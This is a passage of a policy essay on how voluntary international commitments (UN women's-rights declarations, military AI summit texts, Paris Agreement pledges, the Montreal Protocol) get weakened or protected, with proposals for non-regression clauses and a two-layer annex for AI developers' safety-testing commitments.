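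The model doesn't explain why the United States then joined the consensus. It could have blocked the declaration but perhaps did not want to be the only country to do so. Sauerbrey could also present the retreat as a victory, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Affirms Women's Equality as U.S. Retreats on Abortion Issue* reports she did. "We have heard from countries that our interpretation is their interpretation," she told reporters. She called the amendment redundant but said it had "accomplished its goals".

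The assurances probably required other governments to concede little, because the Platform had already left changes to abortion law to national decision-making. But refusing to amend a text cannot stop a delegation from announcing its own interpretation. The other governments at least kept that interpretation out of the declaration, so a later delegation would have to rely on press remarks to prove that anyone had shared it.

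### Consensus in 2025 and a vote in 2026

The UN General Assembly kept the Platform in circulation between anniversaries. In December 2010, for example, it adopted the resolution *Follow-up to the 4th World Conference on Women and full implementation of* (2010) without a vote. At the thirtieth anniversary in March 2025, ministers used the first paragraph of the UN Commission on the Status of Women's *Political declaration on the occasion of the thirtieth anniversary of the Fourth* (2025) to reaffirm the Platform, the outcome of the 2000 review and the declarations from four later anniversaries. They also committed to carry them out fully.

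The rest of the negotiation was harder. Women Deliver, an advocacy group, reports in *CSW69 Political Declaration* that the United States and Argentina pushed to delete the word "gender", and that other delegations feared a vote until the last moment. The word stayed in, and the Commission adopted the text by consensus, although the American representative said that several aspects made it "impossible" to support, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Session, Commission on Status of Women Adopts Declaration Urging Full, Accelerated* (2025). That source dates the adoption to the closing day, while UN Women Australia's *As the 69th Commission on the Status of Women opens, Member States* (2025) dates it to 10 March.

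In the same debate, Belarus welcomed the absence of any reference to sexual and reproductive health as "a significant step forward", while Brazil regretted it. The declaration has a long paragraph on health, including maternal and menstrual health, but it retains the commitments on sexual and reproductive health only by reaffirming the Platform in its first paragraph.

Women Deliver concluded that the declaration did not dilute existing commitments, which is true of the Platform. The model helps to explain how the declaration could still omit health, because different defaults applied to different parts of the text. The Platform would stand whatever the ministers did, but a new paragraph on health could be included only if no one objected. A delegation that wants to leave health out again can now cite a recent consensus text that did so.

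A year later, in 2026, the Commission voted on its "agreed conclusions", which it negotiates on a new theme each year, separately from the anniversary declarations. The theme that year was access to justice. IISD's *CSW70 Agrees Roadmap for More Inclusive Governance* (2026) reports that the United States asked members to defer the text, then asked them to withdraw it, and finally proposed eight amendments. The United States objected to language on gender, to commitments on sexual and reproductive health that might imply a right to abortion, and to what it called "censorship language" on regulating AI.

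The members rejected the eight amendments as a package. On 9 March they adopted the conclusions by 37 votes to 1, with 6 abstentions, according to United Nations' *2nd plenary meeting* (2026). The United States cast the only vote against. Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Mali, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to International Business Times UK's *US Under Trump Stands Alone Against UN Women's Rights Resolution As Vote*. Ms. Magazine's *How U.S. Tried but Failed to Wipe Out 70 Years of Global* (2026) called this the first vote on agreed conclusions in the Commission's 70-year history, but International Business Times UK dates the practice of adopting them by consensus only to 1996.

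DSW's *Holding the Line on Women's Rights* (2026) notes that the 2026 text does address sexual and reproductive health and reproductive rights. That fits the model, in which a majority can keep wording that a single reluctant state would veto. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an anniversary declaration and a text on access to justice have different purposes.

The vote also followed weeks of negotiation in a body used to consensus. DSW, an organisation that campaigns on these issues, complained that the final text left out the full term "sexual and reproductive health and rights" and did not mention bodily autonomy or sexual violence in conflict. Delegates may have given up some of that wording to get the United States to agree, which it never did. They may also have needed the concessions to keep other governments from joining the United States, since Egypt and Saudi Arabia did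 not vote even for this version.

Voting bodies can also use procedural motions to keep a definition closed. Near the end of the session, the United States introduced a separate resolution that would have defined gender as strictly binary. Other members blocked it with a no-action motion, which ends consideration of a proposal without a decision on its content, so they did not have to negotiate the definition. This worked because most members opposed the proposal. A different majority could use the same motion to block an improvement.

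An AI summit could copy the Beijing practice more easily than the vote. Switzerland, for example, could present the 2027 Geneva meeting as a review of how governments and companies have carried out their earlier promises, and state in the invitation that those promises stand if no new text is agreed. But the Beijing reviews started from one document that nearly every government had adopted. A review of the Bletchley Declaration would include China and the United States, while a review of the more demanding Seoul ministers' statement would exclude China.

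### The military AI summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, have been a fairly good test of open endorsement. They have produced three texts, none of which is binding.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50, or about 60 | Yes | Yes |
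| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on 5 February; 40 by 26 February; 45 by July | No | No |

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, gives the lower figure for 2023, and DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gives the higher one. For Seoul, Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI in* (2024) reports 61 endorsements among 96 countries present. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed on the day. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) gives a later total of 45. Even on that count, at least 16 states that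 endorsed the Seoul text had not endorsed its successor.

Each text was more specific than the one before, but the number of endorsements did not fall until 2026. In the Call to Action from REAIM (2023), participants mainly recognise issues and encourage or invite others to act. In Seoul, states added legal reviews and human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025) identified both as potentially important for developing norms, along with data governance, which the Call to Action had already covered. The Spanish text goes into more practical detail, covering audit trails, incident reporting, training before operational use, and testing of each system for a defined purpose.

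Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. In the model, C behaves this way when A and B keep a strict text. But more than the wording had changed. Dawn, which carried the Reuters report, also cites delegates who blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and that governments lost momentum during the delay. A softer text might have attracted more signatures, but it is impossible to know whether the United States would have signed it.

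### What the Spanish summit kept and lost

REAIM's Pathways to Action names both earlier texts and presents itself as "building on" them. The New Delhi declaration on civilian AI did less to link itself to earlier texts. Pathways to Action keeps legal reviews of weapons, data protection, and the principle that people rather than machines are responsible for decisions. It extends that principle to omissions and to every stage of a system's life.

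However, the verb introducing this principle became weaker. In 2023 the participants wrote that "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". In 2026 they wrote that "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do a long list of things, including ensuring such accountability. The stakeholders invited include the endorsing states themselves, which had earlier said they would work on this.

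In the Blueprint, quoted in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, states stressed that it was "especially crucial" to maintain human control over actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Pathways to Action dropped that sentence and does not mention nuclear weapons. Readers can still find the sentence through the reference to the Blueprint, but "building on" a text does not reaffirm each part of it.

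RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks. This explains only part of the omission, because the United States, France and Britain had all endorsed the Blueprint with the nuclear sentence in it, and France and Britain endorsed the 2026 text as well. China and the United States had also each stated in Lima in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the Blueprint's wording also covered the actions that inform such a decision.

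If the drafters removed the sentence to attract the United States or China, the concession failed. Under open endorsement, a host usually has to fix the wording before it knows who will sign, so it may weaken a text for a country that then doesn't sign. The simple model leaves out this risk because its states know in advance what the others will accept. A host could reduce the risk by offering the disputed sentence as a separate text with its own list of signatories. In this case, France and Britain could have kept their 2024 position on nuclear weapons without making it a condition of signing the main text.

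Losing signatories is in one respect easier to accept than weakening the text, because the earlier endorsements remain on record. No later summit replaced China's endorsement of the 2023 text or the American endorsement of the 2024 one, so other governments can cite them to China and the United States. Outside the REAIM series, the endorsements of the small group that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026 would also remain on record if later meetings went ahead without some of them.

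The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored resolutions on military AI in the General Assembly in 2024 and 2025, which RSIS describes as a way of bringing ideas from the summits to a broader audience. The Assembly can adopt such a resolution by majority and take up the subject again the following year. The summits have no annual schedule, and the one in A Coruña ended without any sign of another in 2027. If no government offers to host one, the three summit texts will remain as they are, with China endorsing only the first and the United States only the first two.

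## Clauses that forbid going backwards

Signatories of a voluntary text can try to bind themselves against weakening it by including a non-regression clause, which forbids a later commitment from being weaker than the one before it. Applying the clause requires a baseline, a measure of strength, and someone to judge whether the new commitment is weaker.

Climate finance shows why a commitment needs a baseline. At the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, governments called for adaptation finance (money to help countries cope with a changing climate) to at least triple by 2035, but they did not agree which sum to triple. Tripling $40 billion a year would give the $120 billion that developing countries wanted, while tripling $25 billion would give only $75 billion. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that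 governments again failed to agree on a baseline a year later. Without one, nobody can prove that a government has gone back on the promise.

### The progression rule in the Paris Agreement

The best-known attempt at a non-regression rule is in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The agreement is a treaty, but each government writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. Each government must submit a pledge and pursue measures aimed at meeting it, but has no legal duty to succeed. In that respect the pledges resemble an AI developer's commitments.

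Under Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, each party's successive pledge "will represent a progression beyond" its current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". Between rounds, a party "may at any time adjust" its existing pledge "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition" (Article 4.11).

Lawyers disagreed in 2017 about whether the Paris Agreement lets a party lower its pledge, as the first Trump administration was deciding whether to leave or to stay with a lower one. C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a brief from an American climate think tank, argues that Article 4.11 encourages upward changes but does not prohibit others, and that the duty to "maintain" a pledge only means that a party must always have one. The negotiating history supports this reading, since some negotiators wanted an explicit ban on lowering pledges and the others rejected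 it.

Church (2017), in *Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge?*, disagreed. A lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, he argued that "with a view to" requires a certain intention. He compared it to a football rule that players must kick the ball with a view to scoring. They could pass back to their own goalkeeper to build an attack, but they could not shoot into their own net. On his reading, a poor country could slow its cuts for a while to keep them sustainable, but a rich country could not lower its pledge to create coal jobs.

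In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice read "will" in Article 4.3 as prescriptive and found that successive pledges "must become more demanding over time". The legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani found this part of the reasoning weak, although she had acted as counsel for Vanuatu, one of the island states most exposed to climate change. She points out in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* that the drafters used "shall" in eleven of the nineteen provisions of Article 4, and that the other two uses of "will" are only predictions. She thinks Article 4.3 creates a strong expectation but no obligation. The Court's finding also concerns successive pledges, so whether a state may lower a pledge between rounds is still open to argument.

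Whichever reading is right, nobody within the Paris system can enforce the rule of progression against a particular government, so each party decides for itself whether it has complied. According to Rajamani, the rules bar the experts who review countries' reports from judging whether a pledge is adequate. The compliance committee can act when a party fails to submit a pledge, and had taken up 171 such cases by April 2025, but it may not consider a pledge's content. The global stocktake, held every five years, reviews only the parties' collective progress.

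### Brazil and Mexico change the baseline

In December 2020 Brazil submitted an updated pledge with the same percentage cuts as before, but it had revised its estimate of emissions in 2005, the baseline for those cuts. The figures below, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, come from *NDC and the carbon trick maneuver* (2020), an analysis by Observatório do Clima, a Brazilian network of environmental groups.

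| | 2015 pledge | 2020 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2005 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Promised cut by 2025 | 37% | 37% |
| Emissions allowed in 2025 | 1.3 | 1.76 |
| Promised cut by 2030 | 43% | 43% |
| Emissions allowed in 2030 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The new pledge allowed about 400 million more tonnes of emissions in 2030 than the old one. Observatório do Clima accepted that countries should use their latest inventories, and Brazil's revision came from better methods for estimating land-use emissions. But to stay at 1.2 billion tonnes, the government would have had to raise the promised cut from 43% to 57%. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* separately found an increase of more than 400 million tonnes and concluded that Brazil had broken the progression requirement.

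Brazil's pledge was clearly weaker in tonnes, which are what matter for the climate. Brazil could have defended it by noting that the percentages were unchanged and that it had upgraded the 2030 target from "indicative" to a commitment, but that defence works only if the percentage is what counts.

In 2021 Brazil announced a 50% cut. According to The Independent, the same network calculated that this would only return emissions to the level of the original 43% pledge. The calculation depends on yet another baseline, because a 50% cut from 2.8 billion tonnes would leave 1.4 billion, above the original level of 1.2 billion. A newly elected government restored the original level in 2023, and criticism may also have contributed.

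Mexico also changed its baseline in December 2020, though by much less. It had promised to keep greenhouse gas emissions 22% below the level it projected for 2030, and it raised that projection from about 973 million tonnes to 991 million. This increased permitted emissions by about 14 million tonnes. Greenpeace Mexico sued, and in 2021 a federal court provisionally suspended the new pledge and restored the previous one. No body under the Paris Agreement has the power to do this. Mexico replaced the disputed pledge in 2022 with a target of 35%.

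A government can also weaken its pledge while raising every number in it. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* examines India's pledge for 2035, which raises all three numerical targets from the 2030 pledge. One target is for emissions intensity, the amount emitted per unit of economic output, which India would have to reduce only half as fast between 2030 and 2035 as under the earlier pledge. If the economy grew at the same rate in both periods, total emissions could rise faster than before. The pledge still satisfies the wording of Article 4.3, because each party chooses its own measure.

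### "Transitioning away from fossil fuels", 2023 to 2026

Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement applies to each country's own pledge, not to what governments promise together at their annual conferences. In Dubai in 2023, governments called on one another to contribute, in a "nationally determined manner", to several global efforts, including "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The promise was qualified, but it was broader than anything earlier conferences had agreed about fossil fuels.

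The 2024 conference in Baku did not repeat the phrase. A Saudi official told delegates that the Arab Group would not accept any text targeting specific sectors, including fossil fuels.

In Belém the following year, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for the transition. A draft included the roadmap until the final hours, according to UN News (2025), but the adopted text mentioned only the "UAE Consensus", the official name for the Dubai outcome. A reader has to look up the Dubai text to learn that it concerns fossil fuels. Colombia then tried and failed to add "transitioning away" to a separate decision on cutting emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the dispute held up the closing session for more than an hour.

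France's ecological transition minister, quoted in Dawn, accused Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and many other emerging economies of refusing the language. Gas Outlook's *COP30 ends weakly but with hope for external action* reports that a group including Saudi Arabia, India and China said they still needed fossil fuels for economic growth, and that a Saudi representative wanted each state to be free to "build its own path". Saudi Arabia's deputy environment minister argued that "the issue is the emissions, it's not the fuel", as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *‘Empty Deal’ at COP30 as Petrostates Block Progress on Fossil Fuel Phaseout*. On that view, a country could keep burning oil if it captured the carbon.

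The argument about separate paths is a better objection to a roadmap than to repeating the Dubai sentence, because that sentence already let each country decide how to contribute. The argument about emissions does apply to the Dubai sentence, but Saudi Arabia joined the consensus on that sentence in 2023.

The dispute came to a head in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The final draft recalled the Dubai outcome "in its entirety" but did not mention fossil fuels, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*. It included an aim to expand carbon capture. Saudi Arabia and Russia had resisted anything stronger. The European Union, Britain, Panama and several vulnerable island states rejected the draft, and Panama's negotiator complained that it weakened language from earlier decisions. The conference ended on 22 November, the first since 2009 to finish without an overall political text.

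Other accounts put more of the blame on the EU. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the conference presidency who said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and the EU then objected to provisions on trade. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries were ready to adopt the draft despite its faults. Some of their negotiators said a voluntary initiative such as the roadmap did not belong in a formal decision. One accused European governments of hypocrisy for buying African gas while calling for an end to fossil fuels. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they suggest that oil producers were not solely responsible for the failure.

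Even the number of supporters is in dispute. Hindustan Times reports that more than 130 countries wanted to restate the Dubai promise. Chatterjee and Kung found the claim of 130 supporters implausible because whole groups of developing countries were opposed, but they were writing about the roadmap, and a government could easily support restating the promise without wanting a new plan for carrying it out.

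The EU and its allies could refuse a weaker text partly because the Dubai decision would remain. Conferences cannot revoke a decision once the chair has gavelled it through, according to Argus Media. But European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes that provisions on adaptation and early warning systems were lost with the rest of the text. Governments have not repeated the direct wording on fossil fuels, now three years old, at any of the three conferences since.

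A non-regression clause could have kept earlier collective promises in force unless a later text withdrew them by name. Saudi Arabia would then have gained less from leaving the phrase out. But a later conference could also omit the clause.

### A clause for testing AI models

Suppose that an AI developer has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. A simple non-regression clause might read:

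> The developer will run at least as many safety tests on each new frontier model as it ran on the previous one.

The baseline is the previous model, and the measure is the number of tests. The clause does not specify a judge, but anyone can count the tests if the developer publishes a list. The invented figures below show why counting tests is not enough.

| Testing | Tests | Hours per test | Total hours | Hours on biological weapons |
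|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 10 | 40 | 400 | 200 |
| New model, shorter tests | 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| New model, easier subjects | 10 | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| New model, safety filters left on | 10 | 40 | 400 | 200 |

The developer doubles the number of tests but shortens them so much that the total work halves. It could truthfully announce twice as many tests as last time, much as India could point to three higher targets. Measuring total hours would prevent this, but the developer could then move most of the hours to subjects where it expects no trouble. If the clause also fixed the hours for each risk, the developer could still leave the model's safety filters on during testing. The evaluators would see the model refuse dangerous requests and learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the filters. All the figures in the last row match those for the previous model.

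A more careful clause has to cover the risks, the hours and the access together:

> The developer will test every new frontier model for each risk listed in its published testing record for Model A. For each risk, it will give evaluators at least as many working hours and as much access to the model as it did for Model A, and will finish testing at least as long before release. It may replace a test only if an independent evaluator, named in advance, publishes a finding that the new test is at least as likely to detect a dangerous ability.

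This version compares every new model with Model A instead of with its predecessor, for two reasons. If each round of testing only had to be "broadly comparable" to the last, a developer could cut testing by 10% each time, and the fifth new model would get only 59% of the original testing. A moving baseline would also discourage extra testing. A developer that spent 600 hours testing one worrying model would have to spend 600 on every later model, so it might spend only 400 on the worrying one.

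The developer could still get around the clause by calling a major release an "update" so that it doesn't count as a new model. It could also assign less experienced evaluators, whose hours would count the same. The independent evaluator might depend on the developer for fees and future access, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A fixed baseline also becomes less adequate as models grow more capable, because forty hours of testing may reveal less about a model that can work unattended for days than about one that answers one question at a time.

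### Would developers promise less?

The main objection to such clauses is that parties promise less at the start if they cannot weaken their commitments later. According to C2ES, this was one reason the negotiators of the Paris climate agreement rejected a ban on lowering pledges. Some of them also thought the agreement would last longer if a government in difficulty could adjust its pledge instead of leaving.

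The objection that a strict ban on going backwards leads to weaker pledges is plausible, but evidence from the Paris Agreement cannot settle it. Every party negotiated under the same rules, so there is no group with a strict ban to compare with a group without one. Parties may have made weak pledges because they feared being locked in or because they lacked interest in cutting emissions.

Trade policy partly supports the objection. Members of the World Trade Organization promise maximum tariffs and normally have to compensate their trading partners if they want to raise those maximums. Many chose maximums far above the tariffs they charge. India's average maximum is about 50%, while the average tariff it charges is about 17%. One would expect such a gap if a government wanted to keep room to raise tariffs, although part of India's gap arose because it later lowered its tariffs voluntarily.

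The argument that flexibility keeps parties from leaving looks weaker. In 2017 the permissive reading of Article 4.11 gave the United States a way to stay in the Paris Agreement with a lower pledge, but it announced its withdrawal anyway. It rejoined in 2021 and has since left again. One country's decisions prove little about the other parties, but the United States was the party negotiators had most reason to worry about, and flexibility did not keep it in the agreement.

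Even if the objection is right and developers promise less under such a clause, a lower promise can be worth more if they keep it. Suppose a developer without a clause promises 400 hours of testing for its first model, then cuts this to 200 for the second and 100 for the third. With a clause, it promises only 250 hours per model but keeps to it. Over three models, it does 750 hours of testing with the clause and 700 without, and the third model, probably the most capable, gets two and a half times as much testing. If the developer would have kept its original promise of 400 anyway, the clause reduces total testing by 450 hours.

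Drafters could reduce this drawback by allowing limited retreats. A week before negotiators finished the Paris Agreement, a draft of Article 4.11 still allowed a party to lower its pledge in special circumstances, according to a post quoted by Church. An AI developer could similarly fall below its minimum level of testing for one model if it published the reason before release and met the minimum again for the next one. The clause would have to list the acceptable reasons, or the developer could cite pressure from competitors every time.

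## Fixing the commitment while letting technical details change

A rule against weakening a commitment also preserves its drafters' mistakes, and those drafting AI commitments have to write about models that don't exist yet. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, researchers published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which their best GPT-4 setup scored 39%. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model scored more than 70% on the hardest part of the set. If the governments at Bletchley had defined a dangerous model as one that could answer 60% of the questions, the definition would have covered no models at first and most new models from the leading developers soon afterwards.

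Freezing a text also shuts out countries that had no part in writing it. More than 60 of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration had not signed the Bletchley one and could reasonably ask why they should treat its definitions as settled. And drafters overlook things. The Seoul annex on safety science probably left out models that a developer uses only in-house, and nobody could have closed that gap if the text had been final.

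These are good reasons to revise numbers, tests and lists, but much weaker reasons to revise the promise. When a test becomes too easy, the developer needs a better one, but the duty to test can stay the same. Drafters can therefore state who has to do what in a stable core and put the technical details in an annex that participants can revise more easily. The core has to refer to the annex so that nobody can cite one and drop the other, as later drafters did with the separate documents at Seoul.

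### The Montreal Protocol's two procedures

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change the limits for a listed substance through an adjustment, but adding a new substance requires an amendment. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the rules for adjustments in *Article 2* of the Protocol and the rules for amendments in *Article 9* of its parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer.

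| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Change the limits or dates for a listed substance | Add or remove a substance |
| Notice before the meeting | Six months | Six months |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing and a majority of developed countries | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Ratification | None | By each country, normally two-thirds of the parties before it takes effect |
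| Who has to comply | All parties | Only parties that ratify |
| Start | Normally six months after formal notice of the decision | Normally 90 days after enough ratifications |

In September 2007 the parties used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, chemicals used mainly in refrigeration and foam. According to IISD (2008), they were responding to rising production in developing countries, which observers linked to a climate scheme that had accidentally rewarded it. The drafters of the original schedule could hardly have foreseen this side effect.

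UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* sets the new dates for phasing out HCFCs. Developed countries had to cut HCFCs by 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015, and finish in 2020. Developing countries had to freeze their use and production in 2013, cut by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and finish in 2030. FacilitiesNet's *MOP-19 Sets Accelerated Phaseout for HCFCs* gives 2030 as the previous deadline for developed countries. They could still use 0.5% for servicing equipment until then, so the change was smaller than it looks.

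*Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* reports that all 191 parties agreed by consensus, so they did not need the voting rule. The new schedule became binding on all of them on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting.

Amendments take much longer. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs, which had replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. This needed an amendment because the treaty did not yet control HFCs. UNEP's *Kigali Story* records that the amendment took effect in January 2019 and needed only 20 ratifications to do so. IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026) reports that Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify in August 2026, almost ten years after Kigali. The parties had recommended a review of Article 9 to speed up amendments as early as 1990,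 in UNEP's *Decision II/16*, but the article still requires ratification.

The voting rule for adjustments has changed since 1987. The original rule required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could block a decision. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption condition with the two separate majorities. UNEP publishes both texts. Changing who could adjust the limits required the slower procedure, which was sensible because a group that can easily change the voting rule can then use the new rule to change other terms.

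The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging example, but ozone was an easier subject than AI. Industry had substitutes for many of the chemicals, and the 2007 decision promised "stable and sufficient" funding for developing countries' extra costs. The Protocol's adjustments bind every party only because they all ratified a treaty that allows them. A voluntary AI agreement could use the same procedure, but the adjustments would not be legally binding.

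### Koremenos on agreements with an end date

The two-layer design keeps the core in place indefinitely. Another option is to give the whole agreement an end date and plan to renegotiate it then. Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an end date can make a promise more credible. A government that cannot predict who will gain from an agreement may refuse to sign a permanent one, or sign it and later break it. It can more safely promise to comply for five years if it knows it can then ask for new terms.

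Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room to keep expanding. Both groups could accept quotas that would expire. Members changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in 1983.

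To find out how common such terms are, Koremenos and her team studied 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, chosen at random from the UN's treaty collection and dating from 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged how uncertain the parties' situation had been, and another recorded what the agreement contained, so that neither answer would influence the other. About 60% of the agreements dealt with highly uncertain conditions, and these were more likely to have an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports end dates in just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

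She had worked out the reasoning in an earlier article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2003), with a model of two states that share a gain from cooperating:

> State 1's result = m + e + u₁
>
> State 2's result = g − (m + e) + u₂

Here g is the total gain, and m is the share state 1 expects. The term e is a surprise in how the agreement divides the gain. It occurs once and persists, while u₁ and u₂ are ordinary fluctuations that change every period. In her simulation, g is 8 and each state expects 4. If e is 2, state 1 gets 6 and state 2 gets 2, before fluctuations. After a fixed term, they can renegotiate to bring the shares back towards 4 each.

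Renegotiating has drawbacks, so it isn't always worth planning. In the simulation, the states preferred a permanent agreement when there was a 60% chance of a surprise in either direction, but preferred a renegotiated one as that chance approached 100%. More noise in u made a permanent agreement more attractive, because the states could not tell whether a bad result came from the agreement or from something else. In a version with more than two periods, noise makes it better to wait longer before renegotiating.

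The evidence supports Koremenos's claim about when negotiators choose end dates more strongly than it supports using end dates to protect a particular promise. The coffee agreement's members kept cooperating while Brazil's share shrank, which is reasonable for quotas. But if AI developers kept renewing an agreement and loosened its thresholds each time, their cooperation would also look durable. The coffee quotas lapsed in July 1989 because members could not agree on how to continue them, and prices then fell sharply. Koremenos attributes the quotas' end to success, on the grounds that prices had stabilised and the Cold War was over, but the Cold War had not yet ended.

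An end date makes it easier to reach agreement. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. A summit host with only a few months to produce a text could be tempted to include one, but the faster agreement may also be less durable, according to the same study.

In an essay reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, questioned whether uncertainty always favours flexibility. He drew on Ronald Heiner, who argued that people who don't understand a problem well enough to optimise may do better with simple, rigid rules. Wendt thought this might apply to human rights and perhaps the environment more than to economics. The arguments for flexibility and for rigidity can apply to different parts of an AI text. Participants can adjust a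 test score as they learn, but a simple rule against releasing a model above the agreed limit may be safer if nobody reconsiders it under commercial pressure.

### When a scheduled review helps

A review date can reduce pressure for change at other times, because a dissatisfied government can wait for the review. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an example, and Onderco recounts its history in *Networked Nonproliferation*. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. West Germany worried about its industry falling behind, and the Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against locking future generations into "an iron corset". The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the parties would decide by majority how long to extend the treaty.

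By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections, partly because the United States had given them security guarantees. Opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that were unhappy with the slow progress on disarmament. They could use the deadline to demand more in return for an extension. A review date therefore gives leverage to whichever countries are dissatisfied when it arrives, and these may not be the ones it was meant to reassure.

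The decision scheduled for the NPT parties in 1995 was only about the treaty's duration, so they did not have to rewrite the treaty. The ozone parties kept their reviews even narrower. In 2007 they agreed to review in 2015 the 0.5% that developed countries could use for servicing, and in 2025 the 2.5% a year for developing countries. A government that disliked the rest of the schedule would have to ask for a wider agenda to raise it at those reviews.

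A review that opens the whole text is much more likely to weaken it, especially if the text lapses without agreement and a reluctant state can hold out for concessions. Very frequent reviews give companies a reason to put off expensive changes until they know the next set of rules. If reviews are too rare, though, participants may stop following an outdated annex or call for an emergency meeting.

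Koremenos's point about noise is a reason to review different parts of an AI annex at different intervals. Evaluators can tell quickly that a test is out of date if every new model passes it. It is much harder to learn whether a threshold for biological weapons is at the right level, because attacks are rare and a year without one is weak evidence that the threshold is right. Participants might therefore review test methods every six months and threshold values every two years, with an earlier review only after a serious incident or new evidence that a threshold is too high.

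### An AI commitment in two layers

The core of such a commitment could be short:

> Participants will set and publish thresholds for severe risk from biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control. Developers will test every covered model before deployment and will not deploy a model above any threshold. The annex contains the thresholds, the test methods and the list of covered models. If participants do not agree on a change, the current annex continues to apply.

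The Seoul company commitments already have something like these two layers, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them without anyone else's agreement. A shared annex needs rules that no single developer controls.

| Element | Layer | Revision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to set thresholds and stay below them | Core | All participants have to agree |
| Threshold values | Annex | Lower them by two-thirds, including majorities of the states with frontier developers and of the other states; raise them only by consensus, after an independent published assessment |
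| Test methods | Annex | A technical panel can replace a test after 30 days' notice and a published comparison with the old one |
| List of covered models | Annex | Any model that performs as well as a listed one joins within 30 days; it leaves only when its developer stops using it, including in-house |

The voting rules for the annex also belong in the core. Lowering a threshold requires two majorities, as under the ozone rule, so that countries without frontier developers cannot impose limits on those that have them, or the reverse.

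Because the text is voluntary, a participant can still reject a new value. The core could require it to announce the rejection within 60 days, explain it and keep to the old value. Participants might also fear that a limit will prove too strict and that they will never get the consensus to raise it. They could adopt a lower value for one year, after which the old value would return unless they confirmed the change. This applies Koremenos's end date to a single number and leaves the rest of the commitment unchanged.

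### How the annex could empty the core

Suppose the annex forbids deployment of any model that completes at least half of 40 tasks involved in making a biological weapon. A new model completes 24 (60%), so its developer may not deploy it. Three changes to the annex would allow deployment without changing the core commitment.

| Change to the annex | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 70% | The model's 60% is now below the limit |
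| Use harder tasks but keep the 50% threshold | The model completes 16 of 40, or 40%, and passes |
| Treat the model as an "update" that doesn't need its own place on the list | Nobody tests it |

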